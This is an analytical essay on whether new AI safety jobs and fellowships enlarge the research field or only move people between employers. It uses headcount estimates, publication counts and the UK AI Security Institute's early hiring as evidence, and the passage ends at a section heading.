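# Do new AI safety jobs add researchers or move existing ones?

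## What it means for a job to add a researcher

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems. Such harm includes large-scale misuse, such as in cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over systems that pursue goals of their own. By one estimate, the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-time people whose hours add up to that. Since 2023, governments, companies and charities have created many new AI safety jobs. Anyone who pays for such a job, or for the training that leads to one, has reason to ask whether their funding adds a person to the field or only moves one from another AI safety employer.

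Technical alignment researchers look for ways to train a model to do what its developers and users intend, and to check whether the training worked. Some of them study the model's internal computations, which is called interpretability. Evaluators give a new model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a test network, and measure how far it gets. Governance researchers work on rules for what a company should have to test before a release and who should see the results, and on how a government could verify a claim about safety. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, says its work is needed because people may have no time to respond once a danger is obvious. It says they need early warnings backed by evidence, and ways to verify what developers are doing about the risk.

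Four types of employer hire for this work. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable general AI models, and they run safety teams alongside the groups that build and sell those models. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began as a taskforce in 2023, test models and advise officials. Nonprofits include evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. At universities, professors and doctoral students often do safety research alongside other research without calling it safety, which makes them hard to count.

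Hiring picked up in 2023, when Britain set up its taskforce, the United States announced its own institute and Apollo Research opened. Philanthropic money also went into recruitment. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has a team that funds training programmes, career advice and student groups. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal (2026), one of its members, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. By August 2026 METR had a staff of 35 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider article. By November recruiters were looking well beyond students. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) had just added the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship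 for senior security professionals.

### The accounting

The field's headcount changes in only two ways: people come into it from other work or from study, and people leave it. Over any period, then,

change in headcount = entries − exits.

A move from one AI safety employer to another appears in neither term, because the old employer's loss cancels the new employer's gain in the total for all employers. A manager who fills twenty posts in a year will see this as growth even if all twenty hires came from similar organisations.

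Jan Leike, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024. Leike had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and went to Anthropic to work on much the same problem. Leike left over safety concerns, as had the former OpenAI executives who founded Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). Moves like these can substantially change what research gets done and where, but they don't change the total number of researchers.

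The identity describes what happened. A budget decision depends on comparing that with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the job or programme. A post's net addition is the number of people working on AI safety with the post, minus the number who would be doing so without it. In the identity, this equals the extra entries the post causes plus the exits it prevents. An employer can fill a post in five ways, and in several of them the recorded headcount is a poor guide to the net addition.

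| How the employer fills the post | Recorded headcount, before to after | Net addition |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer: a hire who was not working on AI safety before taking the post or the training that led to it | +1 | 1, or 0 if the person would have entered anyway |
| Transfer: a hire who leaves one AI safety job for another | 0 while the old post stays empty | 0, unless the old employer finds a replacement from outside the field |
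| Internal reassignment: an employee moves to safety from other work in the same organisation | +1 | 1, or 0 if the move would have happened anyway |
| Relabelling: existing work or staff counted as AI safety without a change in what they do | +1 | 0 |
| Retention: the post keeps someone who would have left the field | 0 | 1 |

The mention of training in the definition of a newcomer matters because the main route into AI safety research is a fellowship, a paid research placement of some weeks or months under a mentor. A software engineer who spends three months on a fellowship and then joins AISI is a newcomer, though someone who looked only at the engineer's last position would probably see a transfer.

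Internal reassignment is easy to miss from outside because it needs no job advertisement. A lab that moves five engineers from product work to its safety team adds five people to the field without hiring anybody. If it later moves them back, the field loses five people, although nobody has changed employer. Relabelling looks the same on an organisation chart. A company that renames its spam-filtering team "AI safety" without changing the team's work lists more safety staff but does no more safety research. Retention does not change the headcount. If a researcher whose grant is about to run out accepts a new safety post instead of an offer from a bank, the headcount stays the same, but without the post it would have fallen by one.

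Suppose the field has 1,000 people and a government institute creates ten posts. If ten newcomers take them, the headcount rises to 1,010. If three newcomers and seven people from elsewhere in the field take them, and the seven old posts stay empty, it rises to 1,003. If all ten come from within the field and their old posts stay empty, it remains at 1,000, although the institute can truthfully announce ten hires in every case.

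The net addition can be smaller than the rise in headcount. For example, six of the ten newcomers might have already decided to enter the field, and would have taken jobs at nonprofits that same month if the institute had not hired them. If the nonprofits now cannot fill those jobs, the headcount still rises by ten, but it would have risen by six without the institute, so the institute's posts add four researchers.

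### When a placement grows the field

According to a 2026 audit of seventeen AI safety talent programmes, none of which had published a comparison group, a placement grows the field only if two conditions hold. The person would not have entered the field anyway (the person condition), and the post would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good (the post condition). If either condition fails, the programme has moved people around without enlarging the field.

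Both conditions hold when a physicist who had never considered AI safety takes a course and then fills a post at an institute that had searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The field gains one researcher. If a doctoral student who already has offers from two safety nonprofits takes the same course before accepting one, the person condition fails and the course adds no one. A banker who retrains and narrowly beats another outsider of equal ability to a job would not have entered the field without the training, but the post would have supported one researcher either way.

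If the runner-up in the banker's case already worked at a safety nonprofit, the test would give the wrong answer about headcount. Had the banker not applied, the runner-up would have taken the job and left a post empty at the nonprofit. Because the banker applied, both are at work. The post condition fails, but the field still has one more person than it would have had, unless the nonprofit would have filled the vacancy from outside the field. How often employers hire from outside in this way is a question about vacancy chains, the series of openings that begins when someone leaves one post to fill another.

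The result of the test also depends on which funder applies it. The test suits training programmes, which send people into posts that somebody else pays for. A funder who creates a post meets the post condition almost automatically, since the post would not exist without the money. That funder still has to consider the person condition and what work the hire leaves undone elsewhere. A grant for a post and a grant for training may therefore help put the same person in the same job but deserve different amounts of credit. If both funders claim full credit for that person, their reports will together count two added researchers when the field has gained only one.

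The test misses two benefits, the simpler of which is earlier entry. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says in Bergal's essay that he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that a circle of Oxford friends who were already thinking about AI safety sped things up by around six months. On a strict reading of the person condition, neither case counts as an addition. Counting person-years is fairer, since ten people who each start six months early add five person-years, as much as one newcomer who stays for five years. Someone who expects dangerous systems soon will also value a year of work now more than a year of work later. However, Hazell and Brewer are guessing what would have happened otherwise, and Bergal, who chose the testimonials, calls them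 somewhat cherry-picked.

The benefit of a better match between person and job is harder to quantify. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street but instead spent a year on AI safety internships. Nanda describes the theoretical work in one internship as more or less useless in its effects, and another internship as a poor fit. A job at Anthropic then led Nanda to interpretability, which was a very good fit. Nanda counts as one added researcher, and the later move to Google DeepMind did not add another. But people get more done in work that suits them, and they often find it by changing employers. A transfer can therefore be worth paying for, as long as it isn't counted as growth in the number of researchers.

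### Two views of the supply

People who hire and fund in AI safety disagree about where new researchers come from. On one view, employers are competing for a small pool of specialists. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider that the biggest bottleneck in AI safety research is talent. According to 金融界, METR would ideally be many times its present size and can raise the money, but it struggles to find people even at the salaries it offers. If the pool is fixed in the short run, more money raises pay and moves researchers between organisations, so filling a new post at one leaves a vacancy at another. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) warns that the labs are drawing professors and students away from universities, and with them the expertise that society needs to govern what the labs build.

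Barnes's account is good evidence that METR has trouble hiring, but weaker evidence that the pool is fixed, because an employer with a very high bar would report the same trouble even if thousands of people were entering the field below that bar. A top salary of $503,000 is also weak evidence of what a typical job needs to pay.

The opposing view is that visible jobs and deliberate recruitment draw people into the field. The best data for it come from a survey that Bergal's team ran in 2023. Most of the 329 respondents were already working on catastrophic risks, including AI, or were likely to do so. Asked without prompting for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Seeing that there were realistic jobs also helped change Nanda's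 mind during the year of internships.

The survey has obvious limits, several of which Bergal lists. The funder asked the questions and found some of the respondents through the programmes in question, and the answers mainly cover influences from 2020 to 2022. A survey of people who entered the field also can't show how many would have entered another way. It is still evidence against the strictest form of the fixed-pool view, which holds that nobody's career can be influenced.

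Economists would describe this disagreement in terms of supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of willing, able workers rises when pay rises by one per cent. An elasticity near zero means that employers are competing for the same people. Supply is more elastic over longer periods, since hardly anyone can become an interpretability researcher in a month but a fair number can in three years. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, a forum essay, describes people building up skills, connections and organisational experience from about 2016 to 2021, then using these in safety work from 2022 as the opportunities became clearer. If that is right, the jobs created after 2022 did bring people in, but partly from a reserve that had taken years to build up. The same number of jobs might bring in fewer people once employers have used up that reserve.

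The answer probably also depends on seniority. A job that requires ten years of alignment research can only go to an existing alignment researcher, so filling it almost certainly moves or retains someone already in the field. A senior job can go to a newcomer if experience from another field qualifies them, such as a security engineer's fifteen years in banking. M3 and the Anthropic Residency seek out roughly this kind of person.

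For junior posts the situation is nearly reversed. Most candidates are students or people changing career, so a new post is likely to go to a newcomer. But where many applicants are about equally good, the post condition becomes hard to meet, and training one more of them may change who gets the job without changing how many people have one. Funding a junior post then does more to add researchers than funding another junior training place, at least until employers run short of people to supervise new hires.

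A senior researcher's move to a new job can also slow the field's later growth if they stop supervising students. Suppose a professor who brings two doctoral students a year into AI safety leaves for a lab and takes on no trainees there. The lab's safety team grows by one, and the field's headcount stays the same that year. If no one replaces the professor, the field gains two fewer people every year after that, so the net addition from the lab's post is negative.

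## Counting the people in AI safety since 2022

Stephen McAleese (2025) estimates that the field grew from 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post that updates his earlier count. Technical research grew from about 300 FTEs to about 600, and non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to about 500. Other estimates for 2022 varied widely. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on catastrophic risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500.

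Both counts start from a list of organisations. McAleese looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of FTEs. In 2025 he used an AI research tool to find organisations and visited their websites himself to make the estimates. His 2025 estimates total 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and roughly 500 non-technical FTEs at 49.

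The 2022 total included about 80 technical researchers from outside the listed organisations, mainly independents, academics and trainees. They were identified by going through everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The 2025 tables have no such category, so comparing the two counts understates growth in this respect.

For non-technical work, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, has about four FTEs in the 2022 count and 25 in the 2025 count. A researcher at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on risks from very advanced AI, since the centre also covers ethics and the humanities. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes. If that is right, nearly 20 of the 400 extra non-technical FTEs come from one centre,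 which may not have hired anybody. This is relabelling, but by the person counting rather than the employer.

### Growth rates and missing people

McAleese also fitted curves to the yearly totals since 2010. On these curves, the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and technical FTEs by 21%. A straight line fits the non-technical totals well, and he puts their growth at about 30% a year. Growth calculated directly from the 2022 and 2025 counts is faster, at about 26% a year for technical FTEs and 71% for non-technical FTEs.

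Part of the gap arises because the 2025 model counts an organisation's current staff in every year since it opened. Google DeepMind opened in 2010 and has 30 technical safety FTEs in the table, so the model counts all 30 in 2010. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. One reader objected to the model's figure of about 50 people in the field in 2015, remembering at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the figure was too high.

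His earlier model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. Applied to the 2025 technical table, that assumption gives about 160 FTEs in 2022, while assuming constant staffing gives 386. The direct count that year was 300.

Another reader noticed that revisions keep raising the estimates for earlier years. The estimate for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 model to more than 100 in the 2025 model. Perhaps each new count includes people who had already been working on safety for years but were missed before. In that case, the reader argued, the current count is missing people too, and past revisions suggest that the true number is 50% to 100% higher.

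This argument is weaker than it looks, because the change of model raises the totals for past years even though no one new was found. There is better evidence for an undercount. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that the count measures employment at AI safety organisations, so it leaves out people who do the same research in university departments or at companies that don't use the label. Someone else thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

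### Safety staff at the frontier labs

The one headcount from 2026 covers only the frontier labs. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the underlying numbers a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous digest of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat puts the number of safety staff at about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI.

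Six months earlier, McAleese had put the combined safety staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 105 FTEs, including 25 at OpenAI. He did not list xAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its safety staff eightfold in half a year, so most of the difference must come from what each person counted. McAleese included teams that work full time on technical safety, plus a few governance staff. Olson's definition is unknown, and Mentat points out that alignment research, policy and trust-and-safety work (which includes content moderation) are different jobs. Using Olson's figure for the labs would raise the 2025 total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400 without anyone changing jobs.

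The labs' safety staff are hard to count from outside, partly because publications are a poor guide to staffing. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched, and that the labs don't publish most of their work on making frontier models more capable. A lab could therefore double its safety team while its safety share on this measure fell. The headcounts have the same weakness, since McAleese estimated the size of the labs' teams partly from research agendas and outputs.

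### Papers have grown faster than headcounts

Conference papers should be easier to count than people, because conferences publish complete lists. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The number about AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

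Most of the increase in safety papers came after 2023. There were 126 in 2021 and 2022 combined, 160 in 2023 and 580 in 2024. The 2025 total is at least ten times that of 2022, while the estimated headcount less than tripled.

The difference more likely arose because many authors came to safety topics from neighbouring research without taking a job at a safety organisation. Higher output per researcher is unlikely to explain much of it. Silva found that work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as companies released chatbots and researchers began studying them. Someone who studied the robustness of language models in 2021 could have several safety papers by 2025 after a small change of topic. Whether that person is a newcomer or has only relabelled existing work depends on how much the work changed, which is hard to judge from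 an abstract.

Conference papers also miss much of the work done in the new jobs. In six years of papers, Silva found only 11 mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations and 21 about policy and governance. METR, AISI and the policy institutes hire people to do this work, but they often publish the results as reports or preprints, which the study excluded. The conference totals might therefore include two papers a year from a doctoral student who tries out attacks on a chatbot and none from a new evaluator at METR.

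The definition of safety affects counts of papers as much as counts of people. Silva used a narrow definition, covering research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophic harm, and put research on making an image classifier more reliable in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that included robustness. They searched twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that did not belong. They found 2,874 papers that matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords.

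Silva compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 of these as safety papers, and Silva's method classified those as follows.

| Class under the narrow definition | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 27.3% |
| Reliability and explanation of ordinary models | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| AI ethics | 9.6% |

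The classifications agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so the difficulty is mostly with safety. Many papers in the general class use "safety" in another sense, such as a robot learning cautiously. Even under a fixed definition, which papers belong is somewhat uncertain. A second language model also judged whether safety or ethics was a real goal of each paper, and it agreed with the first judgment 85% of the time, but much of that agreement would have arisen by chance.

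Far more people have written AI safety papers than work in safety jobs. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, almost nine times the 2025 headcount of 1,100 FTEs. Of these authors, 87% had just one paper in the dataset. The other 1,233 come close to the headcount, but mostly by coincidence, since nearly half of the FTEs are in non-technical work. Many of the 9,634 probably helped with one project and then returned to other work, so the figure doesn't show how many experienced safety researchers an employer could hire.

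### Separating arrivals from departures

Publication records become more useful when someone follows the authors over time. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, did this for computer science as a whole, mainly with preprints on arXiv. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so that each author of a four-person paper gets a quarter of a paper. With this rule,

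papers in a year = active authors × average papers per author.

Between 2022 and 2025, the increase in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in papers, and the change in average output per author accounted for 1.1%.

Next they sorted everyone who was active in 2021 or 2025 into four groups.

| Group | Authors |
|---|---|
| New entrants: first computer science preprint after 2021, active in 2025 | 203,928 |
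| Returners: first preprint before 2021, none in 2021, active in 2025 | 36,574 |
| Continuing: active in both years | 68,081 |
| Inactive: active in 2021, no preprint in 2025 | 87,539 |

The number of active authors grew by about 153,000, from 155,620 in 2021 to 308,583 in 2025. About 240,000 authors arrived or returned, and about 88,000 left. The totals alone don't show that more than half of the authors active in 2021 posted nothing in 2025.

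Li and colleagues then checked whether the entrants were new to research. Roughly three quarters of those who first posted on the website between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. New entrants also contributed less, averaging about a third of a paper each in 2025, compared with almost one for continuing authors. Counting authors would therefore overstate how much research capacity had arrived, which is the reason to count FTEs when the data allow it.

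Nobody appears to have published a split of this kind for AI safety. Much of the data exists, since Silva has labelled the papers by topic and year, and Roytburg and Miller have linked theirs to authors. Checking each new safety author's earlier work could distinguish a physicist who changed fields, a machine learning researcher who changed topics, and someone whose existing research was given a new name. The method would still work badly for governance staff and evaluators, many of whom rarely publish at conferences. It would also count researchers as leaving the field if they moved to a lab that keeps its results private.

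### What the growth implies about arrivals

Even without such a split, the totals can set rough limits on how many people entered the field. Growth from 400 to 1,100 people requires 700 entries, plus one for each person who left.

There is no good figure for how many people leave AI safety each year. If the field grew at a steady rate, it had about 400, 560 and 785 people at the start of the three years. If 10% left each year, about 175 people left in total and about 875 entered. The computer science authors in the study by Li and colleagues became inactive at a rate equivalent to about 19% a year. At that rate, about 1,030 people would have entered AI safety. But 19% probably overstates how many people leave their jobs, because a researcher can go a year without a preprint and still be employed.

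The increase of 700 may be too large, and one way to test it is to use the founding dates in the tables. In 2025, 438 of the 1,093 listed FTEs worked at organisations founded after 2022. If every older organisation already had its 2025 staff in 2022, and the first count missed many of them, then the field had 680 FTEs in 2022, including 25 at three organisations that later closed. The increase would then be 413.

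Founding dates slightly overstate how many organisations are new. The tables list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and an advocacy organisation that opened the same year. Its five advocacy FTEs are among the 438, even though the institute had only switched from technical work to advocacy.

A harsher assumption is that the 2022 count missed half the field while the 2025 count missed no one. A quarter of the non-technical FTEs in 2025 might also be doing broader work like that at the Leverhulme Centre. The table shows what remains in each case if 10% of people leave each year.

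| Assumption | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Net growth | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both counts are right | 400 | 1,100 | 700 | about 875 |
| Older organisations already had their 2025 staff in 2022 | 680 | 1,093 | 413 | about 650 |
| The 2022 count missed half the field | 800 | 1,100 | 300 | about 570 |
| The 2022 count missed half, and a quarter of non-technical FTEs in 2025 are not AI safety | 800 | 975 | 175 | about 430 |
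| Both counts missed half the field | 800 | 2,200 | 1,400 | about 1,750 |

Even the most pessimistic case requires more than 400 entries in three years. Net growth in that case is only a quarter of the headline figure, but entries fall by just half, because a larger field in 2022 would have had more leavers to replace. An undercount does not necessarily mean slower growth. If both counts missed the same proportion of people, as in the last row, the field gained more people than the headline figure.

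The totals are decent evidence that several hundred people entered AI safety between 2022 and 2025, though that number could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the new jobs only moved existing people around, the 2022 count must have missed about 700 people, nearly two thirds of the field, and the 2025 count must have missed none. The older organisations must also have lost more than 400 people to the new ones without replacing them. It seems very unlikely that all of this happened.

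The growth in headcount to about 1,100 is not evidence that the new jobs caused people to enter AI safety. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 might already have persuaded most of the entrants to work on safety, and they might have found grants or university positions if the new employers had not hired them. In that case, the headcount would have reached about the same level without the new jobs, which would have added almost no researchers.

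We can't infer much about whether new jobs caused the field's growth from its timing, because employers created posts while public interest in AI rose and fellowships expanded. Fellowship organisers expected to train more than 2,000 people in 2026. To separate these causes, a funder would need to know what the people hired were doing beforehand, and what similar people did when no one offered them a job.

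## Where government institutes found their researchers

The early hiring at Britain's AISI is unusually easy to trace because its chair, the tech investor Ian Hogarth, published progress reports that named recruits and their previous employers. The institute began in June 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. According to the first report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the only frontier AI researcher among them when Hogarth arrived was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join the department that April.

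The institute had hired 23 technical researchers by February 2024, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), and more than 30 by that May, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. It now has more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *About* page. The Civil Service's undated job advert *Director AISI* gives a total of about 200, including policy and operations staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported only about 100 employees in May 2026, possibly because it counted just the technical staff.

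These totals make it unlikely that AISI hired only people who were already in the field in 2022, when there were about 300 technical safety researchers in the world. To fill 100 technical posts from that group, AISI would have had to persuade a third of them to work for one employer in London, for less than the labs pay. Many of the hundred must have entered the field after 2022, but they may already have been working in it when AISI hired them. Someone who joined a safety nonprofit in 2023 and moved to AISI in 2025 is a transfer.

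### The first recruits

By September 2023 the taskforce had hired people who had worked at Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The first three organisations work mainly on AI safety, so anyone who came directly from them was already in the field. Microsoft and DeepMind employ far more people on other work than on safety, so an engineer from either could have been new to it.

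The reports give more detail about seven people.

| Recruit | Came from | Earlier work | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral study | Three years in frontier AI | Newcomer, unless the PhD was already on safety |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Machine learning | Academic who changed direction |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Deep learning and alignment | Transfer |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Led work on governing advanced AI | Transfer |
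| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | Social harms of AI | Newcomer from AI ethics |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Led an alignment team | Transfer |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | Cognitive neuroscience | Academic who changed direction |

Some of these labels are debatable. Hogarth wrote that Summerfield had thought about these problems for a long time and had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days. Gal kept his post at Oxford, so he probably added less than one full-time researcher. The list also leans towards well-known people, since a government is more likely to announce the head of a DeepMind team than a little-known software engineer. Transfers probably make up a smaller share of the other hires than the three in seven on this list.

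The transfers may still have been worthwhile. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he expected to have much more effect there than on a lab's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice. He was also uneasy that safety work at a lab speeds up AI progress. He might therefore have left lab work even without AISI, but a researcher with his record would have had no trouble finding another safety job.

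Junior recruits have more varied histories. Xander Davies studied at Harvard, chose AISI over a tech job in San Francisco, and at 25 was leading a red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Alex Souly, a red-team researcher, studied mathematics and machine learning, interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and once worked as a software engineer at Microsoft, according to *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a page from the fellowship programme MATS. If the internship was the training that led to the AISI post, Souly is a newcomer.

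The taskforce also worked through partner organisations, with 11 by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. Some were safety groups, such as Apollo Research and ARC Evals (later METR). Others came from neighbouring fields, including the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Such partnerships can bring outsiders into AI safety without anyone changing employer. A security consultant who spends half of each year testing AI models adds half an FTE but wouldn't appear in a count of AISI's staff. But Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce, had already led a safety evaluation at OpenAI, so this partnership relied partly on existing AI safety expertise.

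### Measuring a team by its years of experience

Hogarth's main measure of progress, his "core KPI", was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. It stood at three in June 2023, all of them Rajkumar's. It passed 50 within 11 weeks and reached 150 by late October, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report (2023). By January 2024 it was 168, or about seven years per person if it covered only the 23 technical researchers.

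Suppose AISI has one post and four candidates. Suppose also, as in the table, that nobody fills the old post of a candidate who transfers and that the outsiders would not otherwise have entered the field.

| Candidate | Years added to the KPI | Net addition to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher with ten years at a frontier lab | 10 | 0 |
| Engineer with ten years on a lab's products and none on safety | 10 | 1 |
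| Security specialist with fifteen years at a bank | 0 | 1 |
| Civil servant whose existing job gets a new title | 0 | 0 |

A manager following the KPI would choose either lab candidate over the security specialist, and would have no reason to prefer the lab candidate who is new to safety. The specialist would add nothing to the KPI when hired, even if they were breaking into test networks within a month. After a year they would have added one year to it, the same as everyone else who stayed.

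The KPI can therefore rise without any hiring. If 23 people each stay for three months, they gain almost six years of experience between them, which could explain about a third of the rise from 150 to 168 years.

Still, in 2023 there was a good case for measuring years of frontier AI experience. Hogarth's first report came out eight weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, where the team was to demonstrate the risks of frontier models. The labs had promised it deep access to those models. An experienced researcher could start testing almost immediately, while a newcomer would have needed someone to learn from, and in June the department had only Rajkumar. The measure was also hard to inflate by relabelling. Moving 100 civil servants into an "AI safety" directorate without changing their work would have added 100 to the department's safety headcount but nothing to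 its years of frontier AI experience.

Experienced people may also attract others. During the first round of hiring, a potential recruit told Hogarth that the taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. After Irving joined, Hogarth named him and three colleagues in an appeal for more applicants. If some of those who responded were new to AI safety, Irving's move helped add people to the field, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they were new.

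Hogarth presented the KPI as a measure of state capacity, the government's own ability to do this work, and it was reasonable for that purpose. It is a poor guide for anyone who wants the field to grow. AISI could have used the same CVs to count how many recruits had never held an AI safety job.

### Who left, and where they went

Krueger returned to academia and AI safety advocacy after about six months. Chowdhury, whom the taskforce announced in October 2023, had stepped back by February 2024, partly to focus on other projects. AISI's *Careers* page now describes Gal as a former research director and Irving, who has since moved to a nonprofit, as a former chief scientist. Leung stayed and became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). At least four of the six senior researchers in the table (everyone except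 Rajkumar) have left.

AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate, and its leaders are a poor guide to one because Krueger and Gal were professors with university posts to go back to. But other staff may not plan to stay long either. Some who turned down much higher pay at AI companies described their time at AISI to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty".

People who leave AISI can still work in AI safety. Peter Wallich, a former AISI risk adviser, now runs a fellowship for safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, a US nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He moved within the field, but his new job may bring more people into it if the fellowship recruits newcomers.

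High turnover at AISI could help the field grow. If successive newcomers each held the same post for two years and then left for safety jobs elsewhere, that post would bring five people into the field over ten years. If they each went back to banking instead, the field would have one extra person at any given time and would keep none of them. A turnover figure would be of little use to a funder unless it separated people who stayed in safety from people who left the field.

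### Faster hiring and slower vetting

British civil service posts normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that this would not work for frontier AI researchers, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the department sought one, arguing that the work was urgent and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The Commission then piloted "Class Approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition if the role and the hiring process met agreed conditions.

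These conditions included several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors how AISI uses the approvals and publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts. It later expanded the pilot and gave other organisations the same option.

Skipping open competition probably favours people who already work in AI safety. A manager with a week to fill a post will tend to approach people whose work they know, and a physicist who has never attended a safety workshop is unlikely to be one of them. AISI's standard process for technical roles is more open to outsiders. Applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. A coding test lets an unknown engineer compete with someone from a well-known lab. AISI can also sponsor visas for people of almost any nationality. It has not published how many people it hired by each route.

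Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say AISI has effectively funnelled top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. This is some evidence that a public employer can hire such people, but they support it by linking to the Commission's own account of its scheme. The claim is also about people entering government, who may include researchers already working on AI safety at nonprofits.

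Some posts require security vetting. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest at least ten. Wallich says this can prevent experts who haven't lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings. An alignment researcher who moves from Berkeley to London can start testing models, but may have to wait years to discuss some results with the intelligence agencies.

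Vetting is less of an obstacle for people who already work in British security, most of whom have probably never held an AI safety job. The New York Times reported that AISI's staff came from the intelligence agencies as well as from academia and tech companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director at the time, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By November 2026 two other directors had replaced him, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

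AISI also has teams that need expertise the older safety organisations had little reason to employ. Its undated list, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, includes posts in a cyber and autonomous systems team, a chemistry and biology team, and a team that studies how AI influences people. A toxicologist who joins AISI to check whether a chatbot gives useful advice on nerve agents is very likely new to AI safety. But team names are weak evidence of who fills the posts, and the only post listed for the chemistry and biology team is for a senior software engineer.

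Even a hire from GCHQ may not add a researcher to AI safety. An analyst who used to track foreign hackers and now tests whether AI models can hack is new to the field, but someone who already assessed AI threats for GCHQ and does the same for AISI has only changed employer. Earlier headcounts probably missed the second person because intelligence agencies do not list their staff online, so a later headcount would wrongly count the move as growth.

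### The American and European offices

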